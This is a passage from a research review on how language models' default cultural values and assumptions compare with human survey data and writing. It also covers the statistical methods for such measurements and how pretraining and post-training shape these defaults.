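Neither measure depends on the order of the options, so mistaking "agree strongly" for "agree" counts as much as mistaking it for "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance does take order into account. It is the smallest average number of steps that the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. When neighbouring options are one step apart, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. After the first option, the running total is 30% for the country and 0% for Model A. After the second, it is 45% and 5%. Continuing through the options gives a distance of 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.4 steps per answer for Model A, compared with 0.2 for Model B.

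Like a difference between averages, a correlation between averages does not capture how widely answers vary. Neither does any study that records only a model's most common answer, because it discards that variation before making the comparison.

### Eleven countries and one cluster

The table shows how strongly the ten models' answers correlated with people's across the 23 questions. The middle column averages over prompts in all 11 languages that asked for "a human", and the last column uses English prompts that named the culture being compared.

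| Country | "A human" | Culture named |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.10 | 0.20 |

By default, the models answered like people in four rich countries: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of people in the other three countries. Naming a culture in the prompt always brought the models' answers closer to those of people from that culture, but often not close enough. When the prompt asked for an Indian person's answers, the models' answers still correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans and only 0.20 with those of Indians.

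Changing the language of the prompt altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes rarely matched real differences between countries. Answers to Russian prompts even matched Russians' views slightly less closely than answers to prompts in the other languages did.

Many of the models' average answers were close to the middle of the scale, and the clear exceptions were mostly progressive. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how justifiable homosexuality is, the models averaged 8.71, while people averaged 4.64 in the ten countries where the question was asked. About 98% of the models' replies put the environment before economic growth, while in four of the 11 countries most people put the economy first. On ten ethical questions, the gap between the strictest and most permissive country was generally a quarter to half as large in the models' answers as in people's.

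One question asks respondents to pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Obedience appeared in 6% of the models' lists and 24% of people's, and in Egypt the figures were 11% and 56%. Thrift appeared in 3% of the models' lists and 33% of people's. The order of the options can't be the main reason for these gaps. Both qualities come late in the list, which always had the same order, so the models may have picked five others before reaching them, but determination also comes late and appeared in 74% of the models' lists.

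Models from the United States, Europe and China all showed this profile. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) reached a different conclusion using 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. Two American and two Chinese models agreed or disagreed with each statement, and the researchers had used other prompts to establish what agreement implied on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions. However, the comparison included only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which guaranteed a gap but not its direction. The direction is therefore some evidence that a model's origin affects its answers, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much the models differ overall.

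### Imagined respondents

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had models invent a group of people rather than give one opinion. A typical prompt asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report what they said. GPT-3.5 then labeled each invented reply as for, against or neither. The model's score on a topic was the share of replies in favor, which they compared with the share in favor in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

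The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country. They asked the models to predict opinions without specifying whose, so the answers also showed whom each model takes "people" to mean by default. In Dutch, five of the six models generated groups whose opinions were closer to those of Americans than to those of the Dutch. In Danish, three models leaned toward the United States, and in Portuguese none did. In English, all six generated groups closer to Americans than to the English-speaking countries taken together.

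Models with better language skills didn't reliably match local opinion more closely. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the more skilled models matched better in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, the more skilled ones matched better in English and worse in Dutch, with no clear difference in Danish or Portuguese. The best match scores for any model were only about 0.4.

Noise accounted for part of the mismatch between the models' answers and people's. When Rystrøm and colleagues drew repeated samples from the human data, the samples correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The models' repeated answers agreed less than that in every language, which limited how closely they could match people's answers. A model's consistency predicted its match with people better than its language skills did.

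The method records variety within a population, which most questionnaire studies ignore, but Rystrøm and colleagues lost some of it when they compared the shares by rank. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90%, 70% and 20% of Danes supported three policies, while 54%, 52% and 50% of a model's simulated Danes did. The rank correlation would be perfect, even though the model had nearly erased the differences in support between the policies.

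### Predicting what other people find acceptable

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the size and the pattern of differences separately. In its human data, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, would be in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted each society's average rating, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, for all 150 combinations of behavior and situation.

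For size, the researchers used the standard deviation, a common measure of spread:

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages across societies

A value of 1 would mean that the model had the differences between societies at full size. The four models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, so they made the differences less than half as large as the survey did. (This is spread between societies, whereas the invented example above concerned spread among people in one country.)

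Eriksson and colleagues also correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies, one scenario at a time, to see whether the models captured the pattern of differences. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best with kissing and flirting and worst with ordinary behavior such as talking. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior, so the training text would contain more about them.

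The estimates' weak correlation with the real differences between societies is a more serious failure than their compression. A forecaster who can't tell which societies are strict does well to guess close to the world average. In the standard statistical case, squared errors are smallest when the spread of the guesses, divided by the true spread, equals their correlation with the truth. For these models that ratio would be roughly 0.3, so their estimates were too spread out for such a weak correlation. Widening the estimates to match the true spread without improving the correlation would increase the errors.

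Prompts in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model, but the added differences weren't always the right ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers when prompted in either English or Arabic.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the four models for ratings without naming a society. For three models, the answers were closest to the ratings the same model had predicted for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to these answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models' default answers therefore resembled their predictions for Americans more than Americans' real answers.

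The human averages came from convenience samples that were 70% students, with an average age of 28. Student status seems to matter little, since students' averages were almost identical to everyone's across societies. On values such as belief in God, the samples also correlated fairly well with nationally representative surveys (0.73 to 0.85). Still, a representative survey of everyday norms might show a somewhat different pattern.

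### Differences within a country

Every comparison so far treats a country as a unit, but *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares models with individuals. It uses the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel from the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, answered 47 questions on values and opinions 20 times each, in English. Two of the ten are the same Mistral model with different amounts of reasoning. The prompts named no country, so the answers reflect the models' defaults.

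Taking a model's most common answer to each question, the researchers calculated its agreement with each person:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

They averaged this over the questions that every model had answered. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09, which is about one step on a question scored from 0 to 10 or less than half a step on a five-option question. Across the whole sample, the models agreed more with Protestants than with Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians (by about 0.05), and more with people who felt comfortable on their household's income than with people who found it hardest to manage (by 0.04). They also agreed more with people who were highly educated or politically interested, and slightly more with women than with men (by 0.01).

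On average, the models agreed least with the youngest and oldest people, but this average combines models with quite different age patterns. Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that models lean toward young people's values may not hold for newer models.

When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of people, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. Differences in population, such as the share of graduates or Muslims, therefore explain little of the gaps. A person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. The 15 social characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and characteristics combined explained at most 43%, leaving more than half of the variation between people unexplained.

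Country mattered much less for most of the models on 21 items about basic personal values than on the full set of questions, which also covers topics such as gay rights, climate change and the European Union. The choice of questions can therefore make a model's lean look more or less national.

A model can also raise its score by choosing middle answers. In the invented country above, always answering 3 would give an average agreement of 0.70, and always answering 1 or 5 would give 0.60, even though three times as many people hold each extreme view as hold the middle one. The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, are also the two that Wightman and colleagues say tend to pick the midpoint. Their checks suggest that this habit doesn't explain the main differences between groups, but it makes the ranking of the models hard to interpret.

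### Objections to using human questionnaires

Models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to values. Studies that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review found that models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, and that paraphrasing a question or adding irrelevant text can change the answer. Another study in their review, Moore and colleagues (2024), found larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. In the 63-question study, 87% of repeated replies matched the most common one, but the repeats all used the same wording, so they don't show whether rewording would change the answers. Eriksson and colleagues reworded the task and changed the answer scale, and all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. Without such checks, comparing two prompts that differ only in the country they name is safer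 than relying on a model's absolute score, because any distortion from the wording affects both prompts.

Translation can change a question's meaning too. "Having casual sex" in the English World Values Survey became sex with "frequently changing partners" in the German one and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. Human respondents also answered these different versions, so the wording may explain part of the gap between two countries' answers.

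Forced choices show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but not how often it would offer an opinion unprompted. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's prompts forced a choice by telling the models not to mention that they were AIs and not to explain their answers. Wightman and colleagues didn't insist on a bare number and accepted refusals, but this left some answers missing. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer 21% of the time, and keeping only the questions that every model answered removed eight, most of them controversial or about particular institutions. Those may be the questions on which the models differ most from people. The section "Measuring defaults in generated text" discusses how far any of these choices carry over to stories and advice.

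Models have probably also seen the questions before. The World Values Survey has published its questions and results for decades, which is one reason the Ghent researchers chose a different survey. But the European Social Survey dates from 2002, so models may well have seen it too. Exposure could shift a model's own answers in either direction, because having read a question doesn't determine which country's answer to give. For predictions, exposure should only help, so good predictions might be recall, but exposure is unlikely to explain poor ones, such as those for everyday norms.

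The most fundamental objection concerns scales that combine several questions. Hofstede's formula combines ratings of job security, personal time and two other items because the answers vary together across human populations in a way that fits a dimension. Rystrøm and colleagues doubt that the same dimension exists inside a model, which may have learned each answer from different text. Some of the questions barely make sense for a model, such as how often it feels nervous or how good its health is. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) found that even among people, value scales built from the World Values Survey allow meaningful comparison only among advanced post-industrial democracies.

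Using single questions avoids much of this. If a model rates divorce as more justifiable than most Indians do, the finding concerns only its answer to that question and requires no theory of what underlies the answer. Researchers still have to choose the right question, which the advice audit did not do.

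## Measuring defaults in generated text

Questionnaires measure how a model responds when asked to rate divorce or to agree or disagree with a statement about obedience. But many people use models to write, so it matters whether a model that scores as authoritarian or individualist on a questionnaire also writes that way.

### Do questionnaire scores predict writing?

Einwiller and colleagues gave the same models several tests of authoritarian attitudes. For the 14 finished models, they correlated the share of authoritarian texts written in response to realistic requests with the share of authoritarian answers on each of the other tests.

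| Test | Correlation with realistic writing | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, fixed answers | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Choice of action in a scenario | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Questionnaires, free answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |

The fixed answers did not predict the models' writing in this sample, but with only 14 models, a fairly strong link is still possible. Free answers to the same statements did better, though the link could be anywhere from almost none to very strong. Einwiller and colleagues also tried to predict each model's writing from all three tests together. The typical prediction was off by 1.3 percentage points, a large error given that the actual rates run from about 1% to 7.7%.

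The order of the options can also affect fixed answers. *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, found that models matched human cultures better when they didn't have to choose from fixed options. Option order probably doesn't explain the correlation of 0.01, because reversing the order barely changed how Einwiller and colleagues' models compared with each other (a correlation of 0.93 between the two orders). A more likely reason is that fixed answers prevent models from doing things they do in prose, such as hedging or criticizing the premise.

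Free text doesn't clearly show a model's values either. Negru and colleagues describe the cultural signals in it as weak, inconsistent and dependent on context, so it is safer to measure a default for one kind of request than to look for a single value behind everything a model writes.

### From a bare prompt to a percentage

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the households in a model's stories include a grandparent. She needs prompts that don't specify who lives in the household, and she needs more than one, because a story about saving money and a story about a leaking roof may feature different families.

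Real requests are a good source of prompt wordings. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench*, the dataset that supplied Einwiller and colleagues' writing requests, from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They picked out requests for help with writing about political issues, removed the issue and any slant, and kept everything else, including the spelling in "write me a poeem about". This gave 3,916 templates. Combining them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a favorable and an unfavorable version, produced 2,490,576 prompts. Only the neutral prompts express no opinion on the issue.

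A prompt can suggest an attribute without naming it. A prompt in Swahili, for example, can suggest countries where Swahili is an official language. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models questions such as what values shape family life, without specifying a place. Across 24 languages, between 43% and 78% of the references were to countries where the prompt's language is official.

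The researcher then samples each prompt repeatedly, at the settings users normally get. She sorts the stories into categories she fixed in advance, without knowing which model wrote each one. One category has to be "not revealed", because some stories never show who lives in the home.

A researcher also needs a reference distribution to compare the model's outputs with. Besides census shares, she could use human writing on the same topic, as Yang, Wenger and So (2026) do in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They measure how much of the range of human texts a model covers, and find that its texts cluster near the middle of that range. Human writing is a fairer standard for fiction, since human authors don't follow the census either. For values, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) separates the values that people in a community hold from those they believe their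 community holds. For example, most people in a town might be happy to live apart from their parents while assuming that their neighbors would disapprove.

Finally, she adds labeled prompts, such as the same request set in Nigeria. If grandparents appear in 5% of the bare stories and 40% of the Nigerian ones, the model can write households with grandparents but usually doesn't when the prompt has no label.

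### How many stories are enough

The number of stories depends on how precise the answer has to be. If about 10% of households include a grandparent and the researcher wants a margin of 3 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, the standard formula gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385

All 385 stories have to reveal the household, so if only 60% do, she needs to generate 385 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 642. Halving the margin would take four times as many. Measuring the difference between bare and labeled prompts also takes more stories, because both estimates contain error. If both shares were near 10%, a 3-point margin on the difference would take about 770 stories that reveal the household from each kind of prompt.

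The formula assumes that the stories are independent, but stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by:

inflation = 1 + (stories per prompt − 1) × correlation within a prompt

With ten revealing stories per prompt and a correlation of 0.05 (a modest value invented for this example), the inflation is 1.45. The researcher now needs about 559 revealing stories, which she could get by sampling 56 prompts 17 times each.

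With only four prompts, she could never reach her target. Any number of stories would carry no more information than 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 independent ones, so the margin of error would stay above 6 points. A claim about stories in general needs many wordings, because repeating a prompt only makes the estimate for that wording more precise.

When none of n independent stories shows an attribute, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. In Rios-Sialer's experiment with love stories about a nurse, no judge marked any couple as same-sex in the version with no supplied opening. With 200 randomly sampled stories, a true rate of up to about 1.5% would still be consistent with that result.

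### Correcting a judge's mistakes

Few researchers can read thousands of stories, so most use an LLM judge to sort them. Einwiller and colleagues' judges caught 38% of the free answers that were authoritarian (the true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flagged 3% of the others as authoritarian (the false positive rate, or FPR).

Consider 1,000 answers, of which 200 are really authoritarian. The judges catch 38% of the 200, which is 76, and wrongly flag 3% of the other 800, which is 24. They flag 100 answers in total, so a true rate of 20% looks like 10%. The correction that Einwiller and colleagues used, called the adjusted count, reverses this:

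p = (observed − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The correction turns the observed 10% back into 20% without identifying which answers the judges got wrong. It also magnifies every other error, because dividing by TPR − FPR, here 0.35, nearly triples it. With 1,000 independent answers, the margin of error grows from about 1.9 points to 5.3. The error rates are also estimates, which Einwiller and colleagues based on 200 hand-labeled answers. The corrected rate would be 26% if the true TPR were 0.30 and 16% if it were 0.46. To account for both sources of uncertainty, they recalculated the result many times, each time drawing new random samples from the model's answers and from the hand-labeled ones.

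When the attribute is rare, false alarms become the main problem. If 1% of texts were authoritarian, the same judges would flag about 3.4% of all texts, and almost nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. True cases are rare in the realistic writing requests, so Einwiller and colleagues trained a separate judge for them to have a very low FPR.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. Suppose two models each give authoritarian answers 20% of the time, but one is blunt and the other polite, and the judge catches 60% of the blunt cases and 25% of the polite ones. Correcting with the overall TPR of 0.38 gives estimates of 33% for the blunt model and 13% for the polite one. Checking some texts by hand for each model and language would reveal this difference in the judge's accuracy.

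Some published accuracy figures don't allow this correction. Ouyang and colleagues hand-checked the character and setting details their model had listed for 800 of the children's stories in their study. The stories at least partly supported 85.6% of these details. This figure is the model's precision. It doesn't count the traits the model missed, so it isn't enough to calculate a true positive rate (TPR).

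### When the judge shares the default

If a story says only that "the family sat down to eat", a judge whose default family is two parents and two children may record a couple with children. The count then mixes the judge's default with the writer's. A judge can also miss behavior it treats as normal. For example, if its default is that daughters obey their fathers, it may not label a daughter's obedience as submission.

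*LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a test of cultural values, argues that a biased jury of models is no problem as long as the same jury rates every model. This works for comparisons between models if the bias shifts all the scores equally, but not for comparisons with people, whose scores in that study came from a 2004 survey rather than from the jury.

The shift may not be equal either, because judges often rate text from their own model family. In the 2025 version of IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to classify the opinions in texts by eight models, including Llama 3.1 70B itself. Ouyang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to read stories by a smaller one. A judge from an unrelated family would be a useful check, though neither choice proves that the results are biased.

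Einwiller and colleagues flag a text only when three judges (one Western, one Middle Eastern and one Chinese) agree. This prevents one judge's bias from getting a text flagged, but it also leaves a text unflagged if any one judge misses the problem. If three judges each caught 72% of cases independently, all three would agree on only 0.72³, or about 37%, of them.

Human coders can share a blind spot too. Two of the IssueBench researchers labeled 500 responses and disagreed on only 14, using clear categories and guidelines they had helped write. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but coders from elsewhere might have written different rules.

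Outsiders can judge whether a social norm sounds reasonable, but may not notice that it would fit almost any culture. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) shows how coders from several cultures can help. People from the United States, China, India and Iran read plots of films from their own country and wrote down social norms that the plots brought to mind. GPT-4o did the same, and other people from each country rated all the norms from 1 to 5. The model's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, but raters from all four countries found them slightly less specific to their culture, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Raters recruited online lived in English-speaking countries, so they may also have failed to notice that some norms were generic.

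Coders should record what a text contains, not how much they like it, because readers may like a text that leaves out much of their culture. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers from several cultures compared morals for stories. They favored morals from their own culture when all the morals came from people, but they preferred a model's morals to human ones in every condition. The models relied heavily on widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and made less use of contested ones such as power.

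### Tests of knowledge and tests of defaults

Many cultural datasets consist of questions with right answers. NormAd, for example, describes everyday situations from 75 countries and tests whether a model can judge if the behavior is acceptable under the local norms. A high score shows that a model can apply those norms when the context calls for them, but not whose norms it follows when the prompt doesn't specify a country.

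Naming a culture in a writing task can blur the same distinction. Negru and colleagues object that prompts such as "answer as an Indian person" mix what a model knows about a culture with how far it represents that culture. As with survey questions, separate prompts would help. Asking what share of Nigerian households include a grandparent would test the model's knowledge, asking for a story about a Nigerian family would test its adaptation, and asking for a story about a family would show its default.

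Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built MAKIEval, which tests open-ended writing by finding the cultural items in a model's text, such as dishes or festivals, and linking them to entries in the database Wikidata. The links make it easy to count these items across languages, but the method would miss a default that involves no nameable item, such as a father who makes all the decisions.

### What the writing datasets can reveal

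IssueBench measures default opinions. In the 2025 version, Röttger and colleagues took five responses to each prompt and counted a model as having a clear default on an issue when at least half of its responses took the same position. By this rule, GPT-4o-mini had a default on 180 of the 212 issues. The default was neutral on 69 of those and favored one side on the other 111, just over half of all the issues.

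IssueBench has no reference distribution of its own, so for 20 issues Röttger and colleagues compared the models with votes by self-declared Democrats and Republicans on an American website. The models were closer to the Democrats on all but three. Sometimes the models went further than either party. For example, they mostly wrote against the death penalty, on which Democrats were almost evenly split. The voters were volunteers, so they may not represent their parties.

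Ouyang and colleagues' dataset, BiasedTales-ML, is better suited to studying stereotypes. Its prompts combine 27 nationalities with religion, social class, the parent's role and the child's gender. Researchers can see how the stories change with each label, but not which nationality or religion a model gives the child when the prompt doesn't specify one. The dataset can still show defaults for details the prompts don't mention, such as where the story takes place.

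*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents DOVE, a method that compares the values in essays by models and by people. It covers 824 topics and about 15,000 human texts from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. A model first lists the values that each text expresses. Merging overlapping values, such as "filial respect" and "filial piety", then cut the list from 1,309 to 213. DOVE represents each set of essays as a distribution over these values and compares the model's distribution with the human one, using a measure related to the earth mover's distance.

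One pair of texts describes a good romantic partner. The Korean writer recommends a man who puts his family's happiness first and doesn't live for drinking with friends, while DeepSeek-V3.1's text emphasizes emotional understanding and each partner's autonomy. This difference would be hard to detect with a questionnaire, since both texts treat a good relationship as valuable.

Lee and colleagues tested whether each method's scores predicted how well 12 models detected culturally harmful content. The average correlation was 0.32 for DOVE, 0.16 for the World Values Survey and 0.01 for NormAd. With only 12 models, even 0.32 could easily be due to chance. Detecting hate speech is also very different from writing a story, so these results are weaker evidence for open-ended testing than a comparison with realistic writing would be.

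*Cultural Authenticity*, by MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), compares models' descriptions of countries with what people consider important in their own culture. The researchers sorted survey answers from nine countries into 11 aspects, such as food, customs and architecture. They then collected 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models and recorded which aspects each description mentioned. Because the prompts named the country, the study measures what models emphasize about a culture, not which culture they assume.

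The three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute to a bias shared through training. Answer length may explain much of this correlation. If a long description mentions all 11 aspects, each gets an equal share of about 9%. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of what people mentioned, so any model that wrote such descriptions would underrepresent them by about 36 percentage points, regardless of any cultural bias. Asking the models the survey question with a length limit would be a better test.

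The metaphor test measures which country a model's answers resemble when no country is named. *Metaphors We Compute By* collected 20 metaphors from one Gemini model for each of five concepts, first with no country named and then for each of five countries. Much like the lean calculation for age, it measured whether the average metaphor with no country named was closer to the American average or to another country's.

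Of the 20 comparisons, six leaned significantly toward the United States. Two leaned away from it, with unlabeled metaphors for success closer to Japan's and those for freedom closer to Brazil's. These two results and one of the six that leaned toward the United States were the weakest, and with 20 comparisons, a few such results could arise by chance.

A more basic problem is that the test compares the model's unlabeled answers with its own picture of each country. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. The unlabeled answers may be far from the India answers because those are so narrow, even if they aren't far from what Indians would write.

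| Dataset | What the prompt supplies | What the model supplies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IssueBench | Political issue, type of text | Opinion | US voters, for 20 issues |
| BiasedTales-ML | Nationality, religion, class, family roles | Traits, settings, cultural objects | Stories with other labels |
| NormAd | Situation, cultural context | Verdict on the behavior | The local norm |
| DOVE | Topic | Values in an essay | Human essays from four countries |
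| Cultural authenticity study | Country | Aspects of its culture | What residents call important |
| Metaphor test | Concept, with or without a country | Image | The model's own labeled metaphors |

Different tests can show different defaults for the same attribute. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues told eight models to choose a place. Not counting countries where the prompt's language is official, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one named both equally. In the metaphor test, Japan came ahead of the United States for only one concept. Models may name Japan because being told to pick a country is a bit like being asked for an interesting example. A story that never mentions a country could still have American prices, schools and holidays.

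## Where the defaults come from

In the earlier invented example, 95% of the households in a model's stories are couples with two children. That lean may come from the training text, amplification in pretraining, the examples and ratings used in post-training, or the developer's written principles. Readers can't tell from the stories alone which of these caused it.

The most reliable way to find the source of a default is to change one part of the training, keep everything else the same and train the model again. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that repeating pretraining for every possible mixture of text is often infeasible. Researchers therefore compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, or repeat only the later stages, which require less computation.

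### The training text

If a default comes from the training text, it should appear during pretraining and change when the text changes. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, looked for both signs in stereotypes. They compared the probabilities that more than 780 checkpoints of small open models gave to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, even in post-training. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the model's training text.

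That link with the text is a correlation, but Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text, which is closer to an experiment. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but moved race scores in one direction on one test and the opposite direction on the other. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance.

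All of this concerns stereotypes, because every sentence names a group. A default, such as the age a model assumes for "a person", could form at a different time. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) is slightly more relevant to defaults. It traced the foods and clothes that OLMo-7B mentioned for 110 cultures back to the model's pretraining text and found that the model favored extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named.

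Amplification is harder to establish. Rios-Sialer argues that models would overproduce the most common patterns even if the training text reflected the world perfectly. Testing this requires comparing a base model's stories, sampled at a temperature of 1, with its training text. The results from Yahia and colleagues show that a model's preferences follow its training text, but they do not show whether the model exaggerates them.

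### How much variety post-training removes

The evidence on narrowing is much better for post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used an embedding model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

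Olmo 3's post-training starts with worked examples, then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety at the first step and ended with 38%. The ordinary assistant lost 38% at the first step and another 23 percentage points at the second, and ended with 34%. Models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning kept 93%.

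Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early loss to the reasoning version's examples, which came from only two other models. The assistant's examples came from more sources. But the assistant also started from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so the two differ in more than their examples.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, such as wrong answers on math and coding tasks. In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories had about as much variety as seven completely different ones, compared with fewer than three for the finished models, but an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The loss is more worrying for prompts about contested values, where the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. But this measure doesn't identify which viewpoints disappeared, so it can't show that the remaining stories have more conventional families.

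In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured narrowing in cultural values. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent, including the person's country, and asked the model to answer a survey question as that person. The test covered six questions and 12 countries at temperature 0. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so a value of 1 means the two vary equally. The table follows one model from the Llama 3.1 70B base through the three steps of the Tulu 3 post-training recipe.

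| Stage | All 12 countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After worked examples | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference pairs | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The worked examples halved the spread and opened a gap between Western countries and the rest, which the later steps didn't close. Part of the base model's spread was error, though. Its answers were off by 1.12 scale points on average, compared with 0.93 after the first step. The base model also received its prompts in a different format, which may account for some of the change. The gap was small in at least one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was at most 0.08. Because the prompts named a country, the result reflects a model's ability to adapt to that country more than its default.

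### Which values post-training adds

A model's answers can become less varied without its average opinion changing, so showing which way its opinions move takes separate evidence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two different sets of worked examples. They then asked the trained models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

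Training a small Llama model on examples from real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on examples from the synthetic Alpaca set raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Each shift matched the majority stance in the examples, with 72.3% of the sampled conversations neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. Only the examples differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that training examples can set the opinions a model expresses, even when developers choose them to teach general helpfulness.

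Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferred answers changes little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually express similar opinions. But in their results on climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, a larger change than Alpaca produced on immigration. When they built answer pairs with opposing opinions, one method substantially changed the opinions the model expressed, while another, which penalizes departures from the earlier model, hardly changed them.

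Training on people's ratings also starts with a model that already has biases. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from Llama and Gemma using the same preference data. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. Training on 77,000 preference pairs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built from Qwen still differed from the other two after that many.

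This contrast resembles the one between individualism and collectivism, though one-word answers are very different from family advice. The reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that already had some post-training, so the experiment shows that the contrast comes from the starting model, but not that it comes from pretraining. The evidence for pretraining is that Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the pretrained versions.

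Post-training pushes some models toward personal choice and others toward cultural norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and assistant versions of several models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow the personal preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

Attitudes to authority show no clear shift either. Einwiller and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 7B base model with the checkpoints after each of its three post-training steps. In realistic writing, post-training lowered the base model's already low rate. On the fixed-answer questionnaires, all three later checkpoints scored higher than the base model. On free answers, the rate was 24.8% in the base model, 42.9% after training on worked examples, and 30.6% at the end. The plausible ranges are wide and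 overlap (11.2% to 48.3% for the base model, 26.6% to 88.6% after the worked examples).

Einwiller and colleagues reasonably conclude that their results don't indicate a strong effect of instruction tuning, their term for this post-training. But the results aren't evidence that it has no effect. A rate that starts near zero can't fall far, the free-answer estimates could hide a large change, and the comparison covers only one model in English.

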